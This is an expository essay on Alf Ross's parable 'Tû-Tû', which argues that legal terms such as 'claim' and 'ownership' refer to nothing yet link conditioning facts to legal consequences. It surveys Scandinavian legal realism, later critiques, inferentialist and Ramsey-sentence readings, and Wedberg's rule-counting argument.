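# Alf Ross's "Tû-Tû": legal words that refer to nothing and still do work

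## The story of the tribe and the legal theory behind it

"Tû-Tû" is an essay on legal language by the Danish jurist Alf Ross (1899–1979). Ross describes an imaginary tribe whose members use a taboo word that names nothing, shows that they can still reason and give orders with it, and then argues that lawyers use words such as "right", "claim" and "ownership" in the same way. The essay first appeared in Danish in 1951, in a volume in honour of the jurist Henry Ussing. Two English versions followed in 1957, one in the *Harvard Law Review* and a slightly fuller one in *Scandinavian Studies in Law*. Ross (2017), *Tû-tû*, is a Polish translation of the Harvard text, and Ross (2008), *Tû-Tû*, is a Slovenian translation of the fuller one. Jesiołowski, one of the Polish translators, thinks the essay is probably Ross's best-known and most discussed work (*Glosa do „Tû-tû” Alfa Rossa*, 2017). Ross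 returned to the idea in later books, one of which treats "responsibility" as a further example.

### The tribe and the missionary

The Noît-cif live on the Noîsulli Islands in the South Pacific. According to the anthropologist Ydobon, they believe that a person who breaks certain taboos becomes "tû-tû". A man becomes tû-tû if he encounters his mother-in-law, for example, and so does anyone who kills a totem animal or eats the chief's food. The term is hard to explain, but Ross's closest description is a dangerous force or infection that attaches to the offender and threatens the whole community with disaster. Anyone who is tû-tû must therefore undergo a purification ceremony.

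The names are a joke: read backwards, Noîsulli is "illusion", Noît-cif is "fiction" and Ydobon is "nobody". Ross cites a monograph by Ydobon, *The Noitcifonian Way of Life*, dated 1950. Andrej Kristan, who translated the fuller version, rebuilt the joke from Slovenian words. In his translation, the anthropologist is Odkin (*nikdo*, nobody) and the monograph comes from a place called Rejkin (*nikjer*, nowhere).

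Ross calls tû-tû "nothing at all, a word devoid of any meaning whatever", in the English wording quoted in Brożek's *On tû-tû* (2015). Breaking a taboo does have real effects, since people feel dread when it happens, but the tribe does not use the word for that dread or for anything else an observer could point to.

Ydobon also mentions a Swedish missionary who spent years trying to convince the Noît-cif that "tû-tû" meant nothing and that their talk of it was heathen superstition. Ross thinks the missionary was right about this but went too far when he denounced everyone who kept using the word as a sinful heathen, because he had overlooked what the tribe uses it to do. In a footnote, Ross identifies the missionary as Vilhelm Lundstedt, professor of law at Uppsala.

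### Hägerström, Lundstedt and the denial of rights

Lundstedt (1882–1955) and Ross both belonged to Scandinavian legal realism, a school that sought to explain law by observable facts and rid it of metaphysics. Its founder, the Swedish philosopher Axel Hägerström (1868–1939), held that the only world is the one in time and space, which people know through experience. Nobody can see or touch rights and duties in that world. Ross acknowledged that Hägerström "opened my eyes to the emptiness of metaphysical speculations in law and morality" (Bjarup 2005, *The Philosophy of Scandinavian Legal Realism*). But Ross was not a disciple, and he relied more on logical positivism, which holds that every scientific statement about reality must be testable by experience.

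Hägerström wanted to explain why everyone talks as if rights existed when they are nowhere in the world. He looked for the answer in ancient Rome and spent more than ten years on the sources. His pupil Karl Olivecrona summarises the result in the preface to Hägerström (1953), *Inquiries into the Nature of Law and Morals*, which Olivecrona edited. Roman notions such as *ius* (right) and *dominium* (ownership) were magical concepts. A Roman who transferred property by *mancipatio*, a formal ceremony, was using set words and gestures to call up a power over the thing, and acting out or proclaiming the power brought it into being. MacCormack (1970), in *Scandinavian Realism*, explains how Hägerström connected Rome to the present. Hägerström was convinced that no set of facts could be identified with a modern right, yet people speak of rights as real things. He concluded that they must mean some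 mysterious power by the word, and that the Roman belief therefore survives in disguise.

Specialists in Roman law did not welcome Hägerström's thesis that Roman legal ideas had a magical origin. Olivecrona attributes this partly to the prose (one footnote runs to 24 pages) but mainly to the thesis itself, which reviewers found absurd. Ross, by contrast, cites Hägerström's arguments as weighty. Ross's parable depends little on who was right about Rome, since he needs only that a legal word can work the way a magical word does, whatever its origin.

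Lundstedt took the denial of rights furthest. He argued that lawyers reverse cause and effect when they suppose that courts protect people because those people have rights. On MacCormack's account of his view, the courts' consistent protection produces feelings of power, which people then voice in otherwise meaningless statements about rights. In a 1956 book, quoted in Bueno Assalin's *A Very Scandinavian Saga (Part II)* (2025), Lundstedt wrote that expressions like "rights" and "duties" should not be used, "not even as terms or labels". In the same passage, he conceded that it would be impossible to remove the words from everyday legal practice, and advised legal writers who feared misunderstanding to put them in quotation marks.

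Ross accepts much of this. The footnote on the missionary, which draws on Lundstedt's earlier writings, begins with a summary that Ross endorses. According to this summary, the only tangible reality in a so-called situation of right is the working of the legal machinery. Under certain conditions, a person can start proceedings that make public power work for their benefit. They can get a judgment and have it enforced, and so enjoy a favourable position, a possibility of acting and an economic advantage.

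Ross and Lundstedt both deny that "right" names a thing. Lundstedt infers that anyone who speaks of rights is talking nonsense about something that does not exist. Ross finds similar views in the French jurist Léon Duguit and, earlier, in Jeremy Bentham. Ross rejects the inference and thinks Lundstedt should instead have asked what characterizes the situations that people call "rights", and how the concept can serve as a tool for describing them.

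The disagreement was fairly new in 1951. Five years earlier, in *Towards a Realistic Jurisprudence*, Ross had treated "right" much as Hägerström did, as an expression for an invisible, mystical power. Bueno Assalin (2026), in *A Very Scandinavian Saga (Part IV)*, dates the start of Ross's retreat from that radical scepticism to "Tû-Tû". Ross's tone towards Lundstedt also hardened afterwards. In *On Law and Justice*, published in Danish in 1953, he accused Lundstedt of a "stubborn desire to attribute absurd ideas to others".

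### Assertions and directives

To block Lundstedt's inference, Ross has to show that people can use a sentence successfully even when one of its words refers to nothing. He therefore needs to explain what people use sentences for, and he distinguishes two uses, with an everyday example of each.

An assertion is an utterance that presents a state of affairs as real, not merely as imagined. If a man says "My father is dead" in English, then in German and in French, he uses three sentences but makes only one assertion, because all three present the same state of affairs, his father's being dead. Ross calls this state of affairs the semantic reference of the assertion. More precisely, the semantic reference is the state of affairs so related to an assertion that anyone who assumes that it exists thereby assumes that the assertion is true.

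The state of affairs a sentence refers to depends on the linguistic habits of the community, not on what the speaker pictures. The man may believe that the soul leaves the body at death, and this belief may affect everything he feels as he speaks. But the semantic reference of "My father is dead" stays the same, and others can establish it without taking any view about souls. This point is important because Ross will treat the tribe's dangerous force in the same way as the departing soul.

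Now suppose the man tells his son, "Shut the door". This utterance also concerns a state of affairs, the door's being shut, but the father presents it as a guide for his son's behaviour rather than as real (the door is presumably open). A directive is an utterance that presents a state of affairs as something to bring about.

Can people make assertions and issue directives with sentences that contain "tû-tû"? Ross takes the directive first, where the argument is very short. Among the things that the Noît-cif say are these two:

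1. If a person has eaten the chief's food, that person is tû-tû.
2. If a person is tû-tû, that person must undergo the ceremony of purification.

Anyone who accepts both and applies ordinary logic arrives at a third:

3. If a person has eaten the chief's food, that person must undergo the ceremony of purification.

The third sentence is a meaningful directive with no mysticism left in it. It no longer contains "tû-tû", which ended the first sentence and began the second, and served only to join them. Ross compares this to inferring *x* = *z* from *x* = *y* and *y* = *z*, which holds whatever *y* stands for, even if it stands for nothing. In logical shorthand, with *E* for eating the chief's food, *T* for being tû-tû and *P* for the requirement of purification, the tribe moves from *E* → *T* and *T* → *P* to *E* → *P*. The step is valid because of its form, which requires only that *T* be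 the same in both places.

The inference holds whether "tû-tû" means nothing or refers to a real dangerous force, so the syllogism is no evidence that the word is empty. Ross has a separate proof for that. But he can use the syllogism to answer the missionary, who wrongly assumed that if the word was empty, the people using it could not be saying anything sensible. A tribe that had never heard of tû-tû and only taught its children sentence 3, along with its counterparts for totem animals and mothers-in-law, would require the same ceremonies of the same people.

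### When "N.N. is tû-tû" is true

The tribe's assertions that particular people are tû-tû are harder to explain than sentences 1 and 2, which are general rules that together yield a directive. "N.N. is tû-tû" looks like a plain statement of fact, but it is unclear what could make it true if "tû-tû" refers to nothing.

Ross answers by looking at when the Noît-cif say it. They do not say it at random. Definite circumstances prompt the utterance, as a death prompts "My father is dead", and Ross sorts those circumstances into two parts:

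- **Affairs 1:** N.N. has broken at least one of the taboos, whether by meeting his mother-in-law, by killing a totem animal, by eating what the tribe had cooked for the chief, or in some other way.
- **Affairs 2:** the valid norm that requires purification applies to N.N. More precisely, if N.N. does not submit to the ceremony, the community will in all probability react against him in a certain way. In the fuller version Ross suggests that they might put him to death.

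When both hold, the tribe takes "N.N. is tû-tû" to be true, so by the definition of semantic reference, the two together are what the sentence refers to. The tribesmen would disagree, because they believe they are reporting the presence of a dangerous force. Ross regards this belief as irrelevant, for the same reason that the soul was irrelevant in the case of the dead father.

It follows that the Noît-cif can have a rational argument about whether somebody is tû-tû. They can ask whether N.N. really did eat from the chief's dish, and whether the purification norm consequently applies to him. It seems to follow as well that Ydobon, who believes in no force at all, could report quite truthfully that N.N. is tû-tû. For a single case Ross thinks it enough to prove either affairs 1 or affairs 2, since in the tribe's way of thinking the two always go together. (This shortcut is only as good as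 the link between them. In a village that had quietly given up the ceremony, proof that N.N. ate the food would no longer settle anything about affairs 2.)

The tribe's beliefs may not be entirely without effect. If a tribesman thought that a charm had driven the force out of N.N. before any ceremony could take place, he would deny that N.N. is tû-tû, even though N.N. ate the food and the norm makes no exception for charms. His belief about the force would affect what he accepts as true. Ross does not discuss such a case, but he admits that the results may sometimes be irrational if people let the idea of tû-tû as something real influence them. His remedy is to expose the mistake when it occurs and clear the imaginary ideas from people's minds, while keeping the word.

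Ross assigns a semantic reference to the whole sentence "N.N. is tû-tû". Neither state of affairs 1 nor state of affairs 2 includes a property of N.N. that the word "tû-tû" could refer to by itself. The grammar suggests that there is such a property, as it does in "N.N. is feverish", and Ross blames the tribe's superstition for this mismatch between the sentence's form and what it refers to.

### The loan and the claim

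At this point Ross drops the pretence and admits what any reader will have guessed, that the story is about us. The real subject is the use of words like "right" and "duty". Ross's first example is a loan. In statutes and judgments one can find rules of this kind:

1. If someone has made a loan, a claim comes into being.
2. If there is a claim, the borrower must repay on the day the money falls due.

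And this is a roundabout way of saying:

3. If someone has made a loan, the borrower must repay on the day the money falls due.

Lawyers speak as if a loan first produced a claim, and the claim then produced a duty to repay. If we leave out the claim and say only that a loan must be repaid when it falls due, the borrower owes the same money on the same day. On Ross's view, "claim" is an empty word, with no semantic reference of its own. When lawyers say that a borrower "becomes indebted", they are talking like the Noît-cif, who say that the killer of a totem animal "becomes tû-tû". Ross calls the loan a conditioning fact, meaning a fact to which the law attaches consequences, and the duty to repay is the legal consequence.

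Ross thinks this way of speaking also reflects how we think about rights. He says we cannot altogether deny that we vaguely imagine a right as an incorporeal power, an inner and invisible mastery over its object. We imagine that this power shows itself when courts give judgment and officials enforce it, but is somehow distinct from that exercise of force. The structure of this idea resembles that of magical thought, in which people first invoke a supernatural power, which then turns into actual effects. Ross suspects that the resemblance is inherited from the beginnings of civilisation.

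MacCormack finds this part of the theory astonishing and sees no evidence that people believe anything of the sort. If asked what they mean by saying that they have a right, MacCormack thinks, they will reply that the law permits them to do certain things. That seems true of most lenders, who want their money back and have probably not thought much about invisible mastery. If so, Ross's account of what people believe is doubtful, and lenders are less like the Noît-cif than Ross suggests. The derivation still holds, since the first two rules about the loan yield the third whatever the lender imagines a claim to be.

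## Does the word refer to anything?

Ross argues by elimination that "tû-tû" has no semantic reference of its own. He takes the two states of affairs the word might stand for, substitutes them for it in the tribe's rules, and finds that no arrangement works.

"Tû-tû" could refer to either of two states of affairs: the person has broken a taboo (affairs 1), or the purification norm applies to the person (affairs 2). The first two sentences of the syllogism are the rules. The food rule makes anyone who has eaten the chief's food tû-tû, and the purification rule requires anyone who is tû-tû to undergo the ceremony.

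### Trying out the candidates

Ross starts from the requirement that a word keep the same meaning in both premises of a syllogism. Otherwise, we could argue that rivers have banks, banks lend money, and therefore rivers have something that lends money.

This requirement rules out what is probably the most natural reading of the two rules. When a tribesman says that eating the chief's food makes someone tû-tû, he seems to be talking about what must happen next (affairs 2). When he says that a tû-tû person must undergo purification, he seems to be talking about what the person did (affairs 1). On this reading, the food rule means that anyone who eats the chief's food must undergo purification, and the purification rule means that anyone who breaks any of the taboos must do so. Both rules make sense, but "tû-tû" means something different in each, so they share no term that could link them. The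 tribe still has its conclusion, but only as the new meaning of the food rule, and nobody has derived it from anything.

Ross therefore tries giving the word a single meaning throughout, first affairs 1 and then affairs 2. He does not try both together, even though he holds that "N.N. is tû-tû" refers to both together. The table adds that case.

| "Tû-tû" stands for | The food rule becomes | The purification rule becomes |
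|---|---|---|
| Affairs 1 | If a person has eaten the chief's food, that person has eaten the chief's food, or killed a totem animal, or met his mother-in-law, and so on. (Analytic) | If a person has broken a taboo, the purification norm applies. |
| Affairs 2 | If a person has eaten the chief's food, the purification norm applies. | If the purification norm applies, the purification norm applies. (Analytic) |
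| Both together | If a person has eaten the chief's food, that person has broken a taboo and the purification norm applies. | If a person has broken a taboo and the purification norm applies, the purification norm applies. (Analytic) |

An analytic sentence is true by the meaning of its words alone and gives no information about the world. If "tû-tû" refers to affairs 1, the food rule is analytic and the purification rule contains the tribe's whole norm. If it refers to affairs 2, the food rule and its counterparts for the other taboos contain the norm, and the purification rule is analytic. If it refers to both together, the result is the same as for affairs 2. The food rule then also includes the broken taboo, but that follows trivially from having eaten the food, so the only new information is that the purification norm applies.

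Any definition of "tû-tû" built from the two states of affairs makes exactly one of the rules analytic, assuming that a person is tû-tû when both hold and is not when neither does. Consider someone who has broken a taboo but whom the purification norm does not cover. If the definition counts this person as tû-tû, then breaking a taboo is enough to make anyone tû-tû, and the food rule is analytic. If it doesn't, then nobody is tû-tû unless the norm covers them, and the purification rule is analytic. Ross's elimination of the word is therefore more thorough than he made it.

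### From "analytic" to "no reference"

Ross rejects the substitution because he thinks that a rule which becomes analytic has lost its semantic reference and is worthless. But definitions are analytic too. Suppose a city's code provides that a man who has never married is a bachelor, and that a bachelor must pay a tax. If we replace "bachelor" with "man who has never married", the first provision, which defines the word, becomes analytic, and the second, which uses it, contains the whole tax law. Nobody would conclude from this that "bachelor" refers to nothing.

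Scientists do this as well. Lindahl and Odelstad (2006), in *Intermediate Concepts in Normative Systems*, recall an example from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. The statement that the stars obey Newton's laws can be tested. A physicist can split it into two statements, first that gravitation obeys Newton's laws and second that gravitation is the only force acting on the stars. Poincaré treats the first as a definition, which no experiment could overturn, so only the second can turn out to be false. By Ross's reasoning, because the first is a definition, it should count against "gravitation" referring to anything.

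A defender of Ross could say that nothing in the tribe's usage shows which rule is the definition, because the same people undergo the same ceremonies whichever rule it is. That is fair, but it would show only that what "tû-tû" refers to is unsettled. A change in the norms might settle it. For example, the elders might decide to excuse men who meet their mothers-in-law by accident. If the villagers still call such men tû-tû, but excused, the word stands for affairs 1. If they stop calling them tû-tû, it stands for something that includes affairs 2.

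According to Odelstad's *An essay on msic-systems* (2009), the Swedish philosopher Anders Wedberg discussed three ways of treating "ownership" in an article on legal science published in 1951, the same year as the Danish "Tû-Tû". A lawyer can define the word by the facts that give rise to ownership, define it by the legal consequences, or leave it undefined and use it as a "vehicle of inference" from the facts to the consequences. The two definitions correspond to Ross's substitutions of affairs 1 and affairs 2, and leaving the word undefined is close to Ross's own view. Ross presents the definitions as failures, but they can equally be seen as options, and a lawyer who chooses one has given "ownership" something to refer to.

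### Brożek's objection

Brożek argues that Ross's method would show that almost any word refers to nothing. Suppose the Noît-cif tribe counts lions, tigers and albino animals as totem animals, and has a rule that people should worship totem animals by sacrifice. If "totem animal" means a lion, a tiger or an albino animal, then "If x is a lion, x is a totem animal" is analytic. If it means something that people should worship by sacrifice, the rule about worship is analytic. If it has the first meaning in one statement and the second in the other, the tribe can't validly infer that people should worship a particular lion by sacrifice. By Ross's method, then, "totem animal" refers to nothing either.

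The same argument would show that "food" refers to nothing, provided that a mango is food and people should share food with the community. The argument needs only a sentence that gives part of the word's meaning and a norm that applies to whatever the word applies to, and a society can adopt such a norm for any word. This is awkward for Ross, who relies on "food" and "totem animal" to explain what affairs 1 is.

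Ross could reply that Brożek's example leaves out another possible meaning of "food": whatever nourishes people. On that meaning, it is a discovery that mangoes are food, and it is a real norm that people should share what nourishes them. Neither sentence is analytic, so the elimination fails for "food".

But the Noît-cif could say the same about "tû-tû". They think it stands for a dangerous force, and on that meaning both of their rules are informative: eating the chief's food brings on the force, and anyone who has the force must undergo purification. Ross is right to leave the force out, since it does not exist, but he knew that before he began substituting because his story stipulates it. No one has stipulated that claims and rights do not exist. A philosopher who believes that rights are real will want to add them to the list of candidates, and the substitutions give no reason to leave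 them out.

Brożek reaches a similar verdict. He argues that logic alone cannot decide whether a word refers, because the answer depends on what one already believes to exist. He therefore suggests a more charitable reading, in which Ross defends a view of the world instead of proving it. People who accept only natural facts have a problem with words like "right" and "obligation", because lawyers use them as if they referred to something. Ross shows that these people can consistently deny that the words refer and still find them useful.

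The weaker conclusion is enough for Ross's argument against Lundstedt. Lundstedt already believed that rights do not exist, so Ross needs only to show that someone who believes this can sensibly keep using the word "right".

### Meaning without reference

Ross switches between saying that "tû-tû" has no reference and saying that it has no meaning. These are different claims, since the word "and" refers to nothing but it would be odd to call it meaningless.

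Ross's definition of semantic reference also fits single words badly, because it concerns the state of affairs that makes an assertion true, and a single word is not an assertion. Caballero Elbersci's *Sobre la teoría de los conceptos jurídicos de Alf Ross* (2017) quotes a passage from *On Law and Justice* in which Ross accepts a general version of this point. Ross says there that the smallest unit with its own meaning is a complete expression, such as "Look, there's a cat", and that the words in it have meaning only through the expressions in which they appear. By this standard, "cat" has no independent meaning either, so the lack of one can hardly be what is wrong with "claim".

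Wedberg's position is easier to defend. He compared "ownership" with the uninterpreted terms of exact science, which a theorist uses to get from some statements to others without first saying what the terms stand for. Lindahl and Odelstad report that Wedberg claimed the linking term has no independent meaning. They think this is very different from calling it meaningless, because its meaning could still consist in its use in rules that connect it with facts and with legal consequences.

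The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related proposal in *Definition and Theory in Jurisprudence* (1954). Hart thought it was a mistake to take the word "right" by itself and ask what it stands for. One should take a whole sentence, such as "X has a right to be paid by Y", and say when it is true. On Hart's account, there must be a legal system, one of its rules must oblige Y to pay in the circumstances, and the law must leave it to X to decide whether to hold Y to this obligation. A person who utters the sentence is drawing a conclusion from the rules in a particular case. None of these conditions mentions a thing called a right. Ross treats "N.N. is tû-tû" in much the same way when he lists affairs 1 and affairs 2, but Hart does not go on to call the word meaningless. (Hart credits the method to Bentham, whom Ross lists alongside Lundstedt.)

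### Ross as an inferentialist

Philosophers have since developed inferentialism, the view that a word's meaning lies in the inferences that its use permits. The word "and" is the simplest case. Anyone who accepts "it is raining" and "it is cold" may infer "it is raining and it is cold", and anyone who accepts that sentence may infer either part. A person who knows these two rules, one for introducing "and" and one for eliminating it, understands the word. In the same way, the food rule introduces "tû-tû" and the purification rule eliminates it.

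The British philosopher Michael Dummett applied this to ordinary words, using the example of "Boche", a term of abuse for Germans. People apply the word to someone because that person is German, and they infer from it that the person is barbarous and unusually cruel. Dummett held that both steps are part of the word's meaning. People who refuse to use the word understand it, but they reject the inference from nationality to cruelty.

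Caballero Elbersci finds both this view and an incompatible one in Ross. The explicit view is verificationism, the logical positivists' doctrine that a sentence about the world has meaning only if experience can confirm or refute it. On Caballero Elbersci's reading, this is why Ross says "ownership" has no meaning. But when Ross explains what the word does, he describes the facts from which lawyers infer ownership and the consequences they infer from it, and to an inferentialist these inferences are the word's meaning. Caballero Elbersci concedes that this reading takes some interpretation, since Ross never says that the facts and consequences fix the word's meaning, or how they are related to it. But philosophers had largely abandoned verificationism by the early 1950s, and Ross later withdrew the remark that such words lack meaning, so there is some reason to prefer the implicit view.

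Verificationism is probably not to blame, though. The positivists applied their test first to whole sentences, and "N.N. is tû-tû" passes it, because anyone can check whether N.N. ate the chief's food and whether the village will punish him if he stays away from the ceremony. Ross concludes that the word is meaningless only because he also requires each word to refer to something of its own, which a verificationist need not require.

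Caballero Elbersci agrees with Ross that these words have no reference, in the sense of a direct tie between a word and an object or state of affairs. Some philosophers think "water" has such a tie to a natural substance, whose nature scientists discovered to be H₂O, but no scientist could discover a hidden nature of ownership. "Owner" does stand for something in more technical senses. In Carnap's semantics, for example, a predicate's extension is the class of things it applies to, so the extension of "owner" is the class of owners. A person can therefore deny that "tû-tû" refers in Ross's sense and still accept that its extension is everyone the Noît-cif may truly call "tû-tû".

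### A Ramsey sentence for "tû-tû"

Sartor (2008), in *Legal Concepts*, connects Ross's analysis with the work of Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap on theoretical terms in science, words such as "electron" that don't name anything directly observable. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, showed how to state a theory without such a word by replacing it with a variable and saying that something satisfies the theory.

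Let *Bx* mean that *x* has broken a taboo, *Tx* that *x* is tû-tû, and *Px* that *x* must undergo purification. The tribe's theory is then

∀*x* [(*Bx* → *Tx*) ∧ (*Tx* → *Px*)].

In words, everyone who has broken a taboo is tû-tû, and everyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification. Its Ramsey sentence replaces *T* with a variable *Z*:

∃*Z* ∀*x* [(*Bx* → *Zx*) ∧ (*Zx* → *Px*)].

According to the Ramsey sentence, there is some condition *Z* such that everyone who has broken a taboo meets it, and everyone who meets it must undergo purification. This is equivalent to the norm that everyone who has broken a taboo must undergo purification. If the Ramsey sentence is true, the norm follows by way of *Z*. If the norm is true, having broken a taboo can serve as *Z*. So can being subject to the norm, or both together. These are the candidates Ross tried or could have tried. He thought he had to choose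 one and found something wrong with each, but the Ramsey sentence does not require a choice.

Carnap added a second sentence to give the missing word its meaning: if any condition fits the theory, then being tû-tû is such a condition. This sentence is analytic. It only fixes how to use the word, while the Ramsey sentence contains all the information about the islands. So the theory has an analytic part, as the substitutions suggested, but that part need not be either of the tribe's rules.

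Sartor uses this comparison to separate understanding a concept from applying it to a legal system. Applying it requires what Sartor calls a "doctrinal commitment", the belief that the inferences that make up the concept hold in that system. *The Nature of Legal Concepts* (Sartor 2007), an earlier paper, contrasts "mere possession" of a concept with its endorsement. A modern Danish lawyer can understand what an outlaw was, a person whom anyone might kill with impunity, without believing that Denmark has any outlaws today. This lawyer accepts Carnap's sentence for "outlaw" but not the Ramsey sentence for present-day Danish law.

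On this view, the Swedish missionary understood "tû-tû", or he could not have preached against it. He rejected the inferences that the tribe drew with the word, but mistakenly described this as discovering that it meant nothing.

The tribe's other inferences are a problem for the inferentialist reading. From "N.N. is tû-tû", every tribesman would infer that N.N. is a danger to the village. If a word's meaning lies in the inferences it permits, this one seems to belong to the meaning as much as the purification rule does. The Ramsey sentence then needs a further clause, that everyone who meets *Z* carries a dangerous force, and this makes the sentence false as soon as anyone breaks a taboo. Ydobon could no longer truthfully say that N.N. is tû-tû. Ross avoids this by treating the tribe's belief in the force as irrelevant to what the sentence refers to, but an inferentialist has to explain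 why only some of the tribe's inferences count towards the meaning. The problem is smaller for "claim" if MacCormack is right about lenders, because a lender who infers from "I have a claim" only that the borrower must repay does not infer a mysterious force.

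## Ownership as a link between facts and consequences

Lawyers could state the law of property without the word "ownership", whether or not it refers to anything. Ross admits this, just as he admits that the tribe could drop "tû-tû". He therefore needs a reason to keep such words, or lawyers would lose nothing by joining Lundstedt's boycott of them. His reason is that the rules would be too many and too clumsy to use without them.

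### Twenty-five rules or ten

Ross gives five examples of property law without the word "ownership":

- If a person has lawfully bought a thing, a court will order anyone who is keeping it to hand it over to the buyer.
- If a person has inherited a thing, a court will award the heir damages against anyone who culpably damages it.
- If a person has acquired a thing by prescription (possessing it for long enough) and has pledged it for a loan that falls due unpaid, the lender can take payment out of the thing.
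- If a person has acquired a thing by occupation (taking something that nobody owns) and has left it to someone by will, a court will order the estate to hand it over.
- If a creditor has acquired a thing by execution (court-ordered seizure of a debtor's goods) and someone else then takes it, a court will punish the taker for theft.

Each example pairs one way of acquiring a thing with one consequence. But heirs can recover their things too, and buyers can get damages. If all five facts carry all five consequences, a full statement of the law needs 25 rules. Ross sets out the general case as a grid, with *p* conditioning facts and *n* legal consequences:

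F₁–C₁, F₂–C₁, F₃–C₁, … Fₚ–C₁
F₁–C₂, F₂–C₂, F₃–C₂, … Fₚ–C₂
…
F₁–Cₙ, F₂–Cₙ, F₃–Cₙ, … Fₚ–Cₙ

The grid contains *n* × *p* rules. Ross then redraws it with "ownership" in the middle. With his five examples filled in, it looks like this:

```
F1 purchase      ──┐               ┌──  C1 recovery of the thing
F2 inheritance   ──┤               ├──  C2 damages for harm to it
F3 prescription  ──┼── OWNERSHIP ──┼──  C3 payment of a lender out of it
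F4 occupation    ──┤               ├──  C4 delivery to a legatee
F5 execution     ──┘               └──  C5 punishment of a thief
```

We now have five rules for how a person becomes an owner and five for what follows from being one, which makes *n* + *p*, or ten, rules. Ross gives only the product, *n* × *p*, and Lindahl and Odelstad cite Wedberg for the sum. Each of the 25 direct rules follows from two of the ten, by the same inference that led the tribe to conclude that a person who had eaten the chief's food must be purified.

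The word "ownership" saves *np* − (*n* + *p*) rules, which equals (*n* − 1)(*p* − 1) − 1. If there is only one fact or only one consequence, this is −1, so the word adds a rule. With two of each, the number of rules stays the same.

| Case | Facts | Consequences | Direct rules | Rules with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross's loan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The tribe's taboos | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The taboos with Brożek's additions | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
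| Ownership | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

By this measure, the Noît-cif as Ross describes them would be better off without "tû-tû", because they would need fewer rules. Brożek supposes that a tû-tû person is also unfit for combat and for hunting, and with those two extra consequences the word reduces the number of rules. In the loan example taken alone, "claim" turns one rule into two. It reduces the number of rules only because other facts, such as a sale on credit, also give rise to claims, and claims have other consequences besides the duty to repay.

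Counting rules is a crude measure, though. Odelstad points out that the ten rules condense into two:

F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₚ → O
O → C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ

In words, anyone who has acquired a thing in any of these ways owns it, and all of these consequences apply to anyone who owns it. But if lawyers can join facts with "or" and consequences with "and", they can also leave out O and write a single rule, F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₚ → C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ. This rule is equivalent to all 25 direct rules together and mentions each fact and consequence once. Most of the saving therefore comes from the lists and doesn't require the word "ownership".

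The word "ownership" lets lawyers list the facts that create ownership separately from the consequences that follow from it. An inheritance statute can provide that the heir becomes the owner, and a criminal code can forbid taking what someone else owns, without either repeating the other's list. Legislators can then change the inheritance rules without amending the criminal code. This is probably a better defence of the word than the fact that it reduces the number of rules needed.

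Ross describes the word "ownership" as a technique of presentation. In the English that Odelstad quotes, O (ownership) "merely stands for the systematic connection" between the facts and all the consequences. Ross thinks legal science's job is to put rules into a simple and convenient order, but that people began this work long before legal science existed, when they formed the first notions of particular rights. Lawyers can group the same rules in more than one way, so Ross says two countries may recognise different kinds of rights without any corresponding difference in the law in force.

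### Who had the idea first

Ross and Wedberg both published this account of "ownership" in 1951. In a footnote to the English version of his article, Ross says that Wedberg's article came out shortly after the Danish original and that Wedberg apparently did not know of it. Lindahl and Odelstad think the two men may have reached the idea independently, and conclude that "no priority can be established".

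The discussion was older than either essay. Odelstad traces it to Wedberg and the Swedish jurist Per Olof Ekelöf in 1944–45. Ross describes a dispute between Ekelöf and another Swede, Ivar Strahl, that ran in Scandinavian law journals until 1950. Ekelöf had asked what one could substitute for "claim" in legal reasoning. Strahl raised the objection about giving the word two meanings, and Ekelöf raised the one about analytic premises. Ekelöf also noticed that the conclusion held whether one substituted the facts, the consequences or both.

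Most of Ross's own substitution argument is already there, and he says that Ekelöf's method put him on the right track. He also gives Strahl credit for describing the concept of a right as a device that serves the technique of presentation. In Ross's view, neither man saw that the conclusion would hold just as well with "old cheese" in place of the right. (In Kristan's Slovenian translation, it is a Carniolan sausage.)

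### Territory, marriage and citizenship

Concepts other than rights can also link facts to consequences. In international law, one set of rules determines which area is a state's territory, and another attaches legal consequences to that status. Ross thinks that calling an area "territory" means nothing unless the two sets of rules are taken together. Lawyers could manage without this word too, but only with difficulty.

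When the facts are linked to a whole bundle of rights and duties, lawyers usually speak of a status. Family law has conditions for contracting a marriage and separate rules about its effects. Constitutional law treats citizenship the same way, as administrative law does the position of a civil servant.

Odelstad uses American citizenship as an example. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, people born or naturalised in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction are citizens, and no state may abridge their privileges or immunities. The right to vote does not follow from citizenship alone, because citizens who are minors cannot vote. Odelstad therefore takes the rule that anyone who is both a citizen and an adult may vote, and rewrites it to say that every citizen either is not an adult or may vote. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the second has citizenship as its only condition,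 so it fits Ross's diagram.

The rewriting causes no trouble because age limits the vote in the same way for people born in the country and people naturalised there. Eligibility for the presidency is harder, since the Constitution excludes naturalised citizens. The rule could say that every citizen either was naturalised or is eligible, other requirements aside. But to apply it, an official would have to ask how the person became a citizen, and the word "citizen" was supposed to make that question unnecessary.

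### When the link misleads

Ross's ten rules are equivalent to the 25 only if every fact carries every consequence. Suppose a country wants to keep farms in families, so it stops lenders from taking land that the borrower inherited. The direct rule that lenders can take payment out of inherited land is now false, and the other 24 are still true. But a lawyer who says that heirs own their land, and that lenders can take payment out of what a borrower owns and has pledged, will derive the false rule along with the others. To prevent this, legislators can either add an exception to the rule about lenders, or deny that heirs are owners and state the other four consequences for heirs one by one.

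New ways of acquiring things carry a similar risk. Suppose a statute says that someone who finds a watch and reports it becomes its owner if nobody claims it within a year. This one sentence adds five direct rules. The finder can now keep the watch, pledge it and leave it to a nephew, and the person who lost it commits theft by quietly taking it back after two years. These results may all be sensible, but the legislators could have enacted them while thinking only about whether the finder could keep the watch.

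Dummett's example of "Boche" shows how a word can license a bad inference. In the passage that Lindahl and Odelstad quote, he says that adding the word to a language produces a "non-conservative extension", which means that it creates new inferences between statements that don't contain the word. Without "Boche", nothing about cruelty follows from "Karl is German". Once people accept that Germans are "Boche" and that "Boche" are prone to cruelty, they can infer that Karl is prone to cruelty. They can do this without ever asserting that Germans are prone to cruelty, a claim somebody might have challenged.

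If all 25 direct rules already hold, adding "ownership" is harmless in this sense, because the ten rules yield those 25 and nothing else about facts and consequences. In the family farm case, the word does yield something new, and it is false. The watch case is different again. Adopting a word can't make Germans cruel, but legislators can give finders certain rights by enacting that they are owners, so the danger there is that they make law by accident.

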